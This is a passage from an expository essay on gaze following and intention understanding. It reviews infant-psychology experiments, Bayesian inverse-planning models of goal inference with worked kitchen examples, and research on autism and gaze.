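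This definition, which follows Tomasello, makes understanding intentions part of joint attention, so a robot without that understanding doesn't qualify. Other roboticists use a much less demanding definition. In *The Role of Motion Information in Learning Human-Robot Joint Attention*, Nagai defines joint attention as following someone's gaze to look at the same object. By that standard, another of Nagai's robots achieved joint attention in 18 of 20 trials, since it turned to within eight degrees of the object the person was looking at.

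The 2006 robot would not meet even a definition that required only mutual awareness, because it could not represent whether the experimenter knew it was looking. It also could not use what it had found to help her. It would turn towards a cup in the same way whether she was thirsty or the cup was about to fall off the table, and it had no way to choose what to do next in either case.

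## The view that gaze is evidence for a model of the person

On the inference view, Nagai's robot would have needed some idea of how people behave when they want different things to work out why anyone was looking at the cup, and more practice at following gaze wouldn't have taught it that. Psychologists have developed this view both as an account of what infants understand and as a mathematical model of how adults judge one another.

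### Two ways to read an action

*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) distinguishes two ways of understanding what an action is about. A goal-directed action is about the result it aims at, as when someone drives a corkscrew into a cork to open a bottle. A referential action is about something already present, as when someone points at a car. Looking is referential too, so a look at a kettle picks out the kettle, but an observer needs to understand actions by their goals to tell what will happen to it.

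Infants seem to recognise goals by judging whether an action is an efficient way to get a result in the circumstances. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, call this the principle of rational action. In one experiment, infants repeatedly watched an animated ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. The researchers then took the obstacle away. Nine- and 12-month-olds looked longer when the ball jumped as before than when it went straight across, even though the jump was more familiar. This suggests they expected the ball to take the shortest route. Infants who had first seen the ball jump with the obstacle behind it, where jumping served no purpose, didn't react this way.

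By 12 months, infants can also infer an obstacle they haven't seen. When a screen hid the space under the jump, they looked longer if removing it revealed empty space than if it revealed an obstacle. The balls had no eyes, so the infants made all these inferences without gaze cues. Csibra doesn't think they needed a notion of wanting or believing either, because the goal and the obstacle are enough to predict what the ball will do.

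Infants look for what an action refers to when someone makes eye contact with them or responds to them, and they search in the direction the person turns. Twelve-month-olds even follow the turns of a non-human object if it has been reacting to them. Csibra attributes early gaze following to "a blind tracking of motion cues in communicative contexts", which is close to the cue view.

Csibra proposes that the two kinds of understanding start out separate and combine in the second year. Adults combine them easily, as when they see someone point at a salt cellar and conclude that she wants it. In 2003 Csibra knew of no good evidence that infants of a year or less could do this. Phillips, Wellman and Spelke had shown 12-month-olds a person looking happily at one of two objects, and the infants looked longer if she then appeared holding the other one. The researchers concluded that the infants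 had used her gaze to predict what she would pick up. Csibra replied that the infants never saw her pick anything up, and might only have noticed that she was now attending to a different object. If he is right, a ten-month-old might follow her mother's glance to the kettle and understand her reaching for it, but be unable to use the glance to predict the reach.

### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle of rational action into a formula for inverse planning. For each possible goal, the observer asks how likely someone who had it would be to behave like this. Their formula used only movements, but gaze fits into it easily:

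P(goal | actions, gaze) ∝ P(actions, gaze | goal) × P(goal)

The term on the left is the probability of a goal given what the observer has seen. To find it, the observer multiplies the two terms on the right for each goal, then rescales the products so they add up to one.

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person did anything. It comes from general knowledge of people, places and times of day, and it determines which goals the observer considers. P(actions, gaze | goal) is the likelihood, which comes from a model of how people plan. Both terms also depend on the surroundings, which the formula leaves out for brevity.

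Gaze belongs in the likelihood because people look at things for a reason. Looking takes little effort and provides information that only some plans need. Someone making tea has to find the mugs, but someone checking whether the kettle is off does not. The likelihood of a look therefore depends on what the person would have to find out to reach each goal, and on what she already knows. If she has just put the mugs out, she has less reason to look at them.

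Baker and his co-authors tested the version without gaze on animations of an "alien" moving through a maze towards one of three places, A, B or C. Sixteen people rated how likely each destination was at various points along the way. When the alien went around a solid wall, they rated A and B about equally likely. When it took the same path around a wall with a gap in it, they rated B less likely, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. Movement alone therefore can't explain the difference in their ratings.

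The best version of the model correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. But a much simpler rule, that the alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. The two differ only when the earlier part of the path matters. In another experiment, 23 people watched an alien make detours and then judged which route it would take from a new starting point. If its earlier detours had all passed through the same spot, people tended to expect it to go there again. A model that allowed for stops on the way reached 0.96 here, while an extended version of the simple rule reached only 0.54. Simple cues are enough for many everyday judgements of where someone is going, which may be why it is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether an observer has a model of people.

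### The kettle again

Suppose an observer thinks the woman in the kitchen has one of three goals: making tea, moving the kettle or checking its switch. She glances at the kettle, which she would be equally likely to do with any of these goals, and then at the mugs.

| Goal | Prior | After she looks at the kettle | Chance of a look at the mugs | Product | After she looks at the mugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
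| Making tea | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.875 |
| Moving the kettle | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Checking the switch | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.075 |

The first glance doesn't change the probabilities of the three goals, because all three involve the object she looks at. The second glance raises the probability of tea to 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875. The observer learns from her gaze which objects she is attending to, and infers the goal from knowing that people who make tea need mugs.

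An observer can also learn from where a person doesn't look. Suppose the woman has had plenty of time to look at the mugs and hasn't. The probability of this is 0.3 if she is making tea and 0.9 under each of the other goals, so the probability that she is making tea falls to 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. A machine that only follows gaze learns nothing from the missing look.

The result depends on the likelihoods, and measurements are needed to show whether people's eye movements differ this much between tasks. If the three likelihoods had been 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the look at the mugs would have raised the probability of tea only from 0.5 to 0.57.

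A machine could reach 0.875 without any model of planning, by counting how often people who looked at a kettle and then at some mugs went on to make tea. This would be a learned cue, though a more elaborate one than a turn of the head. The two approaches make different predictions in unfamiliar surroundings. If the mugs are dirty and the sink is full of soapy water, a model of how people use kitchens makes washing up more likely, but the counts still favour tea unless they include scenes like this one. Researchers can test which approach a machine uses by keeping the gaze the same and changing the room, much as Baker and his co-authors changed the wall.

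Observers can use the same kind of inference to first work out where someone is looking. *Gaze Following as Goal Inference* (Friesen and Rao, 2011) simulated an agent that learns how its own head movements change what it is looking at. The agent then assumes that people's heads work the same way and infers where it would be looking in their position. The "goal" in the title is only the gaze target. The agent models how people turn their heads but not why, so it could infer that someone is looking at the kettle, but not whether they are looking because of tea or because of the switch.

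### Looking in order to find out

In the 2009 model, the alien always knows where everything is, so it never has any reason to look. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spaces. He can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far space. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and buys Korean food.

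People who watched this animation judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The Mexican truck was not in the scene, so an observer who only looked where he looked would have found the Korean truck and then the Lebanese one, and would have had no reason to think of the Mexican one.

To reproduce this judgement, the model has to infer what the student believes along with what he wants. For a single step, it uses:

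P(B, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

S is the situation, V is what the student sees in it, D is what he wants, and A is what he does. B is his beliefs, with B₀ for those before he looks and B₁ for those after. From right to left, the terms give the prior, what he would see from where he is, how seeing it would change his beliefs, and what he would then do. He would have no reason to go around the building if he wanted Korean food most, and he would not have come back if he wanted Lebanese food most.

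The student in the model goes to look because looking helps him get the lunch he wants, not because he has a separate goal of finding things out. Baker and colleagues point out that if the building had a window he could see through, he would sometimes go to the window first. A glance at the mugs serves the same purpose but takes less effort. But their experiments didn't include eye movements, and the student in the model sees everything in his line of sight in all directions at once. The experiments are therefore evidence about how people interpret someone who moves in order to see, and only indirectly about how people interpret gaze.

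### How well the model matches people

In the first of the two 2017 experiments, 16 people watched animations like this one and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far space. In the second, 176 people saw only the path of someone looking for his favourite of three food carts. They knew his order of preference and that some carts might be closed, and had to work out where each cart was. The researchers compared the full model with two simplified ones and with a set of motion cues, such as whether the person moved towards a truck.

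| Correlation with people's ratings | What he wants | What he believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Model in which he already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Model in which walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did best overall, with far fewer adjustable parameters than the motion cues, which needed 10 weights fitted to people's answers in the first experiment and 48 in the second. The second experiment is more impressive because the model closely matched people's judgements about hidden carts, even though it wasn't designed to find them.

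The result for beliefs is weaker, since motion cues did practically as well. The 0.91 for desires is also weaker evidence than it seems. It covers 73 scenarios, but these fall into seven types, and people's ratings of what the student wanted hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers accounted for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios added almost no information about these ratings.

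These correlations also measure agreement with other observers rather than accuracy, because the student is a triangle on a screen and has no actual desires for observers to get right or wrong. The experiments support the claim that people interpret one another by something like inverse planning, but they can't show how often those interpretations are right.

### Where the goals come from

An observer who considers too few goals will be overconfident and sometimes wrong. The observer in the kettle example considered only three. Suppose the woman is clearing the worktop, and looks at the kettle and the mugs because she has to move both. The calculation can't reach this conclusion, and it still gives tea a probability of 0.875, because the probabilities of the listed goals have to add up to one. If the list had included clearing up, with a prior of 0.2 (reducing the other priors in proportion)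 and the same 0.7 chance of a look at the mugs, the probability of tea would have been 0.61 and that of clearing up 0.30.

This is a serious objection to using inverse planning outside the laboratory, where nobody marks the possible goals with letters. One reply is that the observer can generate goals from a rule instead of relying on a list. In the 2009 experiment with detours, the model treated every square of the maze as a possible destination or stop. It is harder to write such a rule for a kitchen. In *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, a 2019 review, Jara-Ettinger points out that desires depend on one another and on the circumstances. Someone might like coffee with sugar but neither on its own, or want coffee only after eating. He suggests that models could build complicated desires out of simpler ones. This would cover many more goals, but far too many for the observer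 to check, and checking even one means working out how a person would pursue it.

In Jara-Ettinger's proposal, a neural network quickly generates a few likely explanations of what someone is doing, and a planning model then tests them. He didn't think the neural networks of the time could infer goals well enough alone. One needed 32 million training examples to do so about as well as a six-month-old, who would have to see almost 175,000 labelled examples a day to see that many by that age.

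Some researchers have since used language models to propose the goals. People have written a great deal about what they do in kitchens, so a language model can suggest making tea, filling a hot-water bottle or clearing up without anyone having listed those goals. The planning model can then reject suggestions that don't fit what the person did, but it can't add any that the language model missed, and the language model is most likely to miss unusual ones. Such a system's knowledge of what people might want comes mostly from text. If it inferred the woman's intention from her glance, that would support the inference view but would be little evidence that sharing attention teaches a machine about intentions.

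### People who do not plan well

Inverse planning assumes that people act sensibly, and they often don't. The models allow for this by making efficient actions more likely without making them certain:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

An action has a higher value if it leads to the goal by a shorter route, and β sets how reliably the person chooses high-value actions. Suppose one move leads to a route two squares longer than another. If β is 2, the better move is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. If β is 0.5, it is e, or about 2.7, times as likely, so a detour is much weaker evidence of where the person is going. These values of β fit best in two of the 2009 experiments. The lower one fit best in the experiment where participants read that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go".

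The 2017 model can also explain some apparent mistakes as sensible behaviour based on a false belief, such as the student's wasted walk around the building. But neither false beliefs nor random error can account for the mistakes of people who are forgetful, impulsive or acting out of habit, since those mistakes follow a pattern. The 2017 analysis excluded 5 of the 78 scenarios because no rational student would have behaved that way. More generally, the same behaviour can fit many combinations of desires and planning errors, and there is a proof that observation alone can't distinguish between them.

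Baker and colleagues reply that people may plan quite well when they are only moving around to get things, which is all their experiments covered. They add that people may expect others to be rational even when those others aren't, in which case the model would still describe how people judge one another. This is a good defence of the model as psychology, but it does little to justify using the model in a machine, which has to be right about the person it is helping. If a woman fills the kettle out of habit whenever she walks into the kitchen, a robot that assumes she has a plan will wrongly infer that she wants tea and keep bringing it to her.

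## Do infants who follow gaze understand the person looking?

Six-month-olds can't say what they think a look means, so psychologists infer it from which looks they follow and which they ignore. A baby who has only learned that head turns are a useful cue should make different mistakes from one who understands that the other person sees something.

### What changes in the first 18 months

In 1975, Michael Scaife and Jerome Bruner published the first evidence that babies follow gaze. According to *Gaze following: A socio-cognitive skill rooted in deep time* (2022), they found that infants start to follow an adult's head turns at two to four months, and that all do so by 11 months. Later researchers have mostly put the start between three and six months.

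Early gaze following isn't very precise. *The Importance of Eyes* (Brooks and Meltzoff, 2002) describes experiments by George Butterworth in which infants turned to the correct side of the room but usually stopped at the first object they came to, even if the adult was looking at another one further round. A cue learner would do the same, because she has learned that something interesting tends to be on that side and would stop once she found an object there.

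Infants also follow heads before they follow eyes. In 1995 Corkum and Moore tested infants aged 6 to 19 months with an adult who turned the head, the eyes or both, sometimes in opposite directions. The youngest infants who reliably followed were 12 months old, and they followed the head when the head and eyes turned in opposite directions. No age group followed the eyes alone. Silverstein and colleagues later reported that 12-month-olds do follow sideways eye movements on a screen, though the doubts about their averages apply here too. The cue view explains the preference for heads easily, because a head is bigger than an eye and usually points the same way. A baby who knew that people see with their eyes should give priority to the eyes. But Brooks and Meltzoff object that a head and eyes turned in opposite directions look so unnatural that they may confuse infants.

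In Moll and Tomasello (2004), an adult looked behind a barrier, at a place the infant couldn't see just by turning her head. Infants of 12 and 18 months crawled or walked far enough to look there too. The simplest cue learner would have stopped at the barrier, since it was the first thing in the right direction. Triesch's simulated infant would have had to stop there, because it can only move its eyes. A cue learner with more experience might look behind the barrier, though. A baby who has just started crawling has many chances at home to learn that when she can't see what someone is looking at, going around the furniture can help.

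Brooks and Meltzoff tested whether infants care if the adult can see. An experimenter sat opposite 96 infants aged 12, 14 or 18 months, made eye contact, and turned her head towards one of two identical toys. With half of the infants, she closed her eyes before turning. Over four trials, infants looked first at the toy she had turned towards an average of 2.06 times when her eyes were open and 0.73 times when they were closed, and the difference held at each age. When her eyes were open, 28 of 48 infants pointed at that toy at least once, compared with 8 of 48 when they were closed.

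So by 12 months infants aren't only following the movement of a head. A cue learner could still pass this test, because people with their eyes shut are usually resting and rarely turn towards anything interesting. The pointing is harder to explain as cue learning. An infant had already found the toy by the time she pointed at it, so the reward of finding it can't have been her reason.

In a second experiment the adult wore either a blindfold or a headband that left her eyes uncovered. The 14- and 18-month-olds looked at her target more often when she wore the headband, but the 12-month-olds did not. Brooks and Meltzoff (2013) propose that infants use their own experience of seeing to interpret other people's. This would explain why infants understand closed eyes before blindfolds, since they shut their eyes every day but may never have worn a blindfold.

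In 2008 Meltzoff and Brooks tested this idea by letting 12-month-olds try on a blindfold. Afterwards these infants were less likely to follow a blindfolded adult's head turns than infants who had tried a similar cloth with a window in it. They had no chance to learn from reward that a blindfolded adult's turns lead to nothing interesting. Even if they had only come to associate the cloth with having nothing to look at, they would still have been applying their own experience to somebody else's eyes. Eighteen-month-olds who had worn a trick blindfold they could see through did follow a blindfolded adult's head turns. I know of no simple learned cue that would produce both results.

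### Linking the person to the object

An infant who turns towards an object may not connect it with the person who looked at it. In *Eyes wide shut*, Meltzoff and Brooks (2007) draw this distinction by describing gaze direction as a behaviour and attention as a state of mind.

Amanda Woodward tested for this connection in 2003. Infants repeatedly watched an actor turn and look at one of two toys until the infants lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys. The actor either turned the same way as before and looked at a different toy, or turned the other way and looked at the same toy. An infant who thinks of the actor as interested in a particular toy should be more surprised when the actor looks at the different toy, even though the movement is familiar.

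The 12-month-olds looked longer when the actor looked at a different toy. The seven- and nine-month-olds didn't, although they had followed the actor's gaze to the toys. Infants of the same ages did notice the change of toy when the actor grasped it as well as looking at it, so the task itself wasn't too hard for them. Young infants may still understand more than their looking times show.

Infants seem to understand reaching even earlier than that. Sodian, Kristen-Antonow and Kloo (2020), in *How Does Children's Theory of Mind Become Explicit?*, cite evidence that when five-month-olds watch a hand grasp one of two objects, they pay more attention to which object it grasps than to the path it takes. By six months, infants also take into account whether the person could see both objects before choosing. Tomasello and colleagues give a more cautious age of nine months for an understanding of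 goals, but that is still younger than the age at which Woodward's infants linked a look with its object.

This order is a problem for the access view. If infants got their understanding of goals from following gaze, they should connect a person with what she looks at no later than with what she reaches for. A supporter could reply that practice at sharing attention eventually leads infants to connect people with what they look at. *Developmental pathways for social understanding* (Brink, Lane and Wellman, 2015) describes a study in which ten-month-olds' responses to a display like Woodward's were related to how much they engaged in joint attention while playing with their mothers. But the study measured both at the same age, so it doesn't show whether either led to the other.

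### Following hands

Most of these experiments put an adult's face directly in front of the infant and keep the adult's hands still, whereas parents at home pick things up. Yu and Smith (2013) recorded the eye movements of one-year-olds and their parents while they played with toys together. The infants rarely looked at their parents' faces, yet infant and parent spent much of the time looking at the same toy, because both looked at whatever either of them was holding. People look at what their hands are doing, so an infant who watches her mother's hands will usually be looking where her mother is looking.

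*Who Leads and Who Follows?* (2025) reports a similar result in free play. Fifteen-month-olds were more likely than five-month-olds to look at the parent before following the parent's attention to an object, but even the older infants did so less than half the time.

Yu and Smith call this joint attention, though it meets only the looser definition that Nagai uses. More importantly, an infant can learn things from a hand that she can't learn from a look. A look points roughly towards several objects, while a hand goes to one and then does something with it. An infant who watches her mother lift a spoon to her mouth sees her mother's goal as well as the spoon. If infants usually come to share attention by watching hands, psychologists may have overestimated how much gaze contributes to what infants learn from shared attention.

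### Does somebody have to address the baby?

Some psychologists think infants treat looks as messages from very early on. Adults who want to tell somebody something usually signal it first by making eye contact or saying the person's name. *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals* (Senju and Csibra, 2008) tested whether six-month-olds need such a signal to follow a look.

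Forty infants, ten in each condition, watched videos of a woman sitting behind a table with a toy on either side of her. She began by looking down and ended by turning to one of the toys. In between, one of four things happened:

1. She looked up at the camera and raised her eyebrows.
2. She stayed still while a moving cartoon covered her head.
3. The same cartoon appeared while a voice said "Hello" in the sing-song tone people use with babies.
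4. The same cartoon appeared while the same voice said "Hello" in a flat adult tone.

Infants followed her gaze after the eye contact and after the sing-song greeting, but not in the other two conditions. They looked at her head for about as long during the cartoon (1.54 seconds) as during the eye contact (1.61 seconds), so looking elsewhere doesn't explain why they didn't follow her gaze after the cartoon. Senju and Csibra conclude that early gaze following helps infants respond to communication directed at them.

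If this interpretation is right, six-month-olds may have the beginnings of referential understanding, because they treat a look as part of a message about something. But the experiment doesn't rule out that they have only learned a cue. Parents who have just made eye contact with their baby often then show her something, so she could learn from reward to follow looks more after eye contact than at other times.

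Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, suspected that any striking action by the woman would work as well as a communicative signal. They showed 22 six-month-olds videos in which she turned to a toy after looking at the infant, shivering while looking down, nodding with or without looking at the infant, or doing nothing. Infants followed her gaze after she had looked at them and after she had shivered, but not when she had done nothing. The results for the two kinds of nod just missed statistical significance. Because people don't shiver to communicate with infants, Szufnarowska and colleagues concluded that a central claim of the communicative theory was false.

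In a reply, Csibra, Hernik and colleagues, in *For the record*, found real faults in the analysis. Szufnarowska and colleagues had measured the size of each effect with a formula meant for comparing two separate groups. For the infants who saw shivering, the correct formula gives:

d = t / √n = 2.045 / √22 ≈ 0.44

The published figure was 0.89. The study also used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction and so makes significance easier to reach. On the two-tailed test that Senju and Csibra used, the result for eye contact is still significant, but the result for shivering narrowly misses significance.

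These corrections weaken the 2014 study, but they offer little support for the claim that only communicative signals work. The t values for eye contact and shivering were 2.16 and 2.05, which are too close to suggest that one signal works and the other doesn't, even if the values fall on either side of the threshold for significance.

Csibra and colleagues also pointed out that every infant had seen all five kinds of video, so eye contact in one might have affected how the infant responded to the next. Gredebäck, Astor and Fawcett (2018) avoided this problem by showing each of 94 six-month-olds only one kind. The infants followed gaze both with and without communicative signals.

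The result for sing-song speech has held up better. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* reports that researchers replicated it with five- to seven-month-olds in Vanuatu, so it is unlikely to depend on Western parenting. *No evidence for adult smartphone use affecting attribution of communicative intention* (2024) also describes the evidence as mixed for eye contact and more consistent for speech. The largest test of the method, by Byers-Heinlein and colleagues (2021), involved over 300 infants in 11 laboratories and confirmed that they follow gaze and improve with age. But the woman in the videos always made eye contact first, so the study couldn't settle this dispute.

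So communicative signals probably help six-month-olds to follow gaze but aren't necessary. Szufnarowska and colleagues think they help by raising attention. Csibra and colleagues reasonably object that this explains nothing unless attention can be measured separately from gaze following. *Physiological arousal explains infant gaze following in various social contexts* (2022) addresses this by measuring infants' bodily arousal, again comparing eye contact, shivering and no signal. If arousal is the explanation, a baby may follow a look more readily after a cheerful "hello" for much the same reason that she would after a loud noise.

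### Following something with no eyes

Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, showed 12-month-olds either a person or a dog-sized lump covered in brown fur. For some infants, the lump beeped when the infant made a sound and flashed its lights when the infant moved. For others, it beeped and flashed just as much, but at times unrelated to what they did. The lump had a face for some infants and none for others. After a minute, it turned 45 degrees towards one of two lamps. The table gives the average number of looks in the direction of the turn minus the number in the opposite direction.

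| What turned | It had reacted to the infant | It had not reacted to the infant |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.62 | not tested |
| Lump with a face | 1.54 | 1.18 |
| Lump without a face | 1.35 | −0.46 |

Infants followed the lump about as much as they followed the person, as long as it had a face or reacted to them. They had never learned that furry lumps turn towards interesting things, so an infant who relied on learned cues would have to generalize from people. She couldn't do that by shape or movement, because the lump with no face and no reactions, which infants ignored, looked much the same and turned the same way.

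Johnson and colleagues think that infants followed whatever showed signs of having a mind. Adults who watched the lump described it as looking around or wanting something in exactly the three conditions in which infants followed it. But a simpler rule also fits, that things with faces and things that react to the infant are worth attending to. The scoring also counted any look to the correct side, so infants may have turned without expecting to find a particular thing there.

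### Predicting theory of mind four years later

If shared attention builds an understanding of minds, babies who follow gaze well should tend to become children who understand people well. In *Connecting the dots from infancy to childhood*, Brooks and Meltzoff (2015) tested the same children at 10.5 months, 2.5 years and 4.5 years.

The first test was much like the one with open eyes. When the children were 2.5 years old, their parents ticked off the words they knew. *From Understanding Eyes to Understanding Minds*, an account from I-LABS, the institute where Brooks and Meltzoff work, gives an average of about 10 mental-state words, such as "want", "think" and "sad", with a range from 2 to 15. At 4.5 years, the children took several theory-of-mind tests, including the one with Sally.

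Infants who followed gaze more often went on to use more mental-state words as toddlers, and toddlers who used more of these words did better on the later tests. Both links remained after Brooks and Meltzoff controlled for the child's general language, the mother's education and the infant's attention to things other than people. Controlling for general language matters because many of the studies in *Do the Eyes Have It?* (2021) found that infants who follow gaze also tend to learn more words of all kinds.

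When one measure predicts a second and the second predicts a third, the first usually predicts the third only weakly. Suppose each of the two correlations were 0.4, which would be respectable for research of this kind. If nothing else connected gaze following with theory of mind, their correlation would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and gaze following at 10.5 months would account for less than 3% of the differences in theory of mind between children at 4.5 years.

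Gaze following isn't a very stable trait in infancy either. *Social and emotional contexts predict the development of gaze following* (Astor, Lindskog and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation of only 0.20 between the scores of 118 Swedish infants at six and ten months. With six trials at each age, some of this instability must be measurement error. Still, because the score only weakly predicts gaze following four months later, it is unpromising as a predictor of a different skill after four years.

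Pointing may be a better sign of understanding than gaze following. Sodian and colleagues report that 12-month-olds who pointed to show an adult something out of the adult's sight did better on false-belief tasks at 50 months. Neither pointing to demand things nor the use of mental-state words accounted for this link. The finding fits Tomasello's view that the wish to share attention matters more than the ability to follow it.

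Other researchers have tried to predict theory of mind from how infants watch people act. Brink and colleagues showed infants of 10 to 12 months a person looking happily at one of two objects, as in the experiment by Phillips, Wellman and Spelke, and measured how quickly the infants lost interest. Forty-five of them returned at age four, and those who had stayed interested longer did better on false-belief tasks, with a correlation of 0.38. The correlation was the same after adjusting for vocabulary, non-verbal intelligence and self-control. But with 45 children, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

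There is a more serious problem with this line of research, which Brink and colleagues acknowledge. Different studies have found opposite effects:

| Age in infancy | Children | Which infants did better on false-belief tasks at four |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 | Those who lost interest faster |
| 10 to 12 months | 45 | Those who lost interest more slowly |
| 14 months | 18 | Those who lost interest faster |

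An infant who loses interest quickly may have understood the action, and one who stays interested may be thinking harder about it. Both interpretations are reasonable, but a theory that can explain either result after the fact doesn't predict much. *Testing the stability of theory of mind* (Poulin-Dubois, Azar and colleagues, 2020) found no link between how infants responded to tests of intention and false belief at 14 and 18 months and how they did on false-belief tasks at age four or five.

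Brink and colleagues also compared the two kinds of predictor in 43 of their children. Five measures together accounted for 27% of the variation in false-belief scores: attention to the person's actions, joint attention, imitation, the quality of play with the mother, and a temperament that inclined the infant to watch people. Only attention to actions and temperament clearly predicted scores independently of the other measures. This result doesn't support the access view, but with so few children and so many overlapping measures, the study could easily have missed a real effect of joint attention.

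Even a strong and consistent correlation wouldn't show that following gaze causes children to understand minds. A sociable baby might watch people more, which would give her practice at following gaze and, separately, more chances to learn what they think. Attentive parents may give their baby more looks worth following and later talk to her more about feelings. Controlling for the mother's education doesn't remove differences like these.

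Astor and colleagues found that gaze following was related to family life. Infants with a secure attachment to their mothers followed gaze more at six months, and infants whose mothers had more symptoms of depression followed it less at ten months. But the researchers measured both attachment and the depression scores that showed a clear link at 12 months, after the gaze tests. So it isn't certain whether family life affected gaze following or the other way around.

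To show that gaze following contributes to theory of mind, researchers would have to train randomly chosen infants to follow gaze and test their theory of mind years later. They could also compare children who differ in one skill but not the other. Parsons, Bedford and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Following and Attention to Objects in Infants at Familial Risk*, found that 15-month-olds who later received a diagnosis of autism followed gaze as often as other infants, which is a reason not to rely on gaze following alone.

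### What each view can claim

The cue view best explains gaze following in about the first nine months, when infants' responses to a look seem to require only learning from reward. After the first birthday, it can explain gaze following only if infants learn more and more separate lessons, about barriers, closed eyes, blindfolds and furry lumps. The blindfold training gave infants no opportunity to learn the lesson about blindfolds that this explanation requires.

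Woodward's results with younger infants, like those with Nagai's robot, are evidence against the strong version of the access view. The longitudinal studies are compatible with the developmental version, but their results would be much the same if gaze following were an early sign of interest in people and taught infants nothing about minds.

The inference view best fits the order in which infants' abilities develop. Infants seem to learn first what people do with their hands, then to connect people with what they look at, and they use their own experience of seeing to judge what somebody else can see. But most of these experiments test only whether an infant links a look with an object or a goal. None shows an infant working out from a look why someone wants the object, which an assistant in the kitchen would have to do. If machines learn about people in a similar order, recordings of what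 people do with a kettle may teach them more about its uses than recordings of who looked at it.

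## Autism, apes and blind children: can gaze following and intention understanding come apart?

Over the same year or two, most infants learn both to follow gaze and to understand what people are trying to do, so it is hard to tell whether one skill depends on the other. People or animals with only one of the skills would be better evidence, and psychologists have looked for them among autistic people, apes and blind children.

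### What a dissociation shows

A dissociation is a case in which someone has one skill without another. If a pianist can read music but can't play by ear, then reading music isn't enough for playing by ear. But playing by ear might just be harder, and everyone who can do it might also be able to read music. A second pianist who plays by ear but can't read music rules out that last possibility. Together, the two pianists are a double dissociation, which shows that neither skill is sufficient or necessary for the other.

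Similarly, gaze following isn't sufficient for understanding intentions if some observers follow gaze without understanding intentions, and it isn't necessary if some understand intentions without ever having followed a gaze.

Even a double dissociation is only weak evidence about how most people acquire the skills. Gaze following could help most children learn about intentions even if some learn without it, and people may no longer need it once they have learned. Researchers also have to test both skills in the same individuals. If one group of children follows gaze well and a different group struggles to understand intentions, there may still be no child who has the first skill but lacks the second.

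### How well autistic people follow gaze

Autism is a lifelong developmental condition that affects social communication, among other things, and varies widely from person to person. Many autistic people make less eye contact than others, and in Baron-Cohen's model, some autistic children's difficulties with beliefs stem from a failure of shared attention. On one common account, autistic people can follow another person's gaze but don't understand what it reveals about that person. If that were true, this dissociation would count against the access view.

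The first half of this account has some support. Falck-Ytter, Thorup and Bölte (2014), in *Lack of Processing Bias for the Objects Other People Attend to*, showed children videos of a woman who looked into the camera and then turned to one of two objects. The children were about three and a half years old. Thirteen were autistic, nine had other developmental delays and 14 were developing typically. All three groups followed her gaze well above chance, with no significant difference in accuracy. The researchers then measured how long the children's first look at each object lasted on the trials where they had followed her gaze.

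| Children | First look at the woman's object | First look at the other object |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 0.58 s | 0.74 s |
| Other developmental delays | 0.66 s | 0.39 s |
| Typically developing | 0.51 s | 0.33 s |

Falck-Ytter and his co-authors conclude that the autistic children gave no priority to the object that the woman was attending to, and so might miss chances to learn. But their first look at her object was about as long as the other children's. They differed mostly in looking longer at the other object, so they may have been more curious about that one and no less interested in hers. The evidence is also mixed, because the autistic children's preference for the woman's object was significantly weaker than that of the children with delays and of 15 typical toddlers tested later, but not significantly weaker than that of typical children their own age.

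Such small groups also can't establish that the autistic children were equally accurate. A larger study of adolescents found autistic participants' accuracy to be 0.63 standard deviations lower on a related task. A comparison of 13 children with 14 would detect a difference of that size only about a third of the time.

A larger study of infants found a similar pattern. In *What are you looking at?*, Thorup, Nyström and colleagues (2021) tested 126 infants at 10, 14 and 18 months. Most had an autistic older sibling, which made them more likely to be autistic, and clinicians diagnosed about two dozen of them with autism at age three. An experimenter sat behind two screens, each with a puppet showing through a hole, made eye contact with the infant, then turned to one of the puppets with an excited "Oj!" On other trials the puppets were gone, and the experimenter turned to an empty hole with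 the same exclamation.

Infants looked first to the correct side on 81% of the trials with a puppet and 83% of those with an empty hole. Those who later received an autism diagnosis did about as well as the rest. They also spent no less time looking at the empty hole, although the researchers had expected them to, since the only reason to look at it was that somebody else had. But they looked back at the experimenter's face sooner than typical infants, after 0.77 seconds instead of 0.97.

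One explanation is that these infants, unlike the others, don't see the hole as something that has caught someone's interest. Another is that they looked back to find out what was going on, which would be a more social response, though Thorup and colleagues think this conflicts with earlier findings. The result is weak evidence because it only just reached significance (p = 0.046), came from one of several measures, and didn't clearly distinguish these infants from the siblings without a diagnosis.

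Findings of this kind don't always hold up. *Altered gaze following during live interaction in infants at risk for autism* (Thorup, Nyström and colleagues, 2016) reported that ten-month-olds with autistic siblings had particular trouble following gaze when the experimenter moved only the eyes. The 2021 analysis, which had about twice as many infants, found that eye movements alone were harder for every group to follow.

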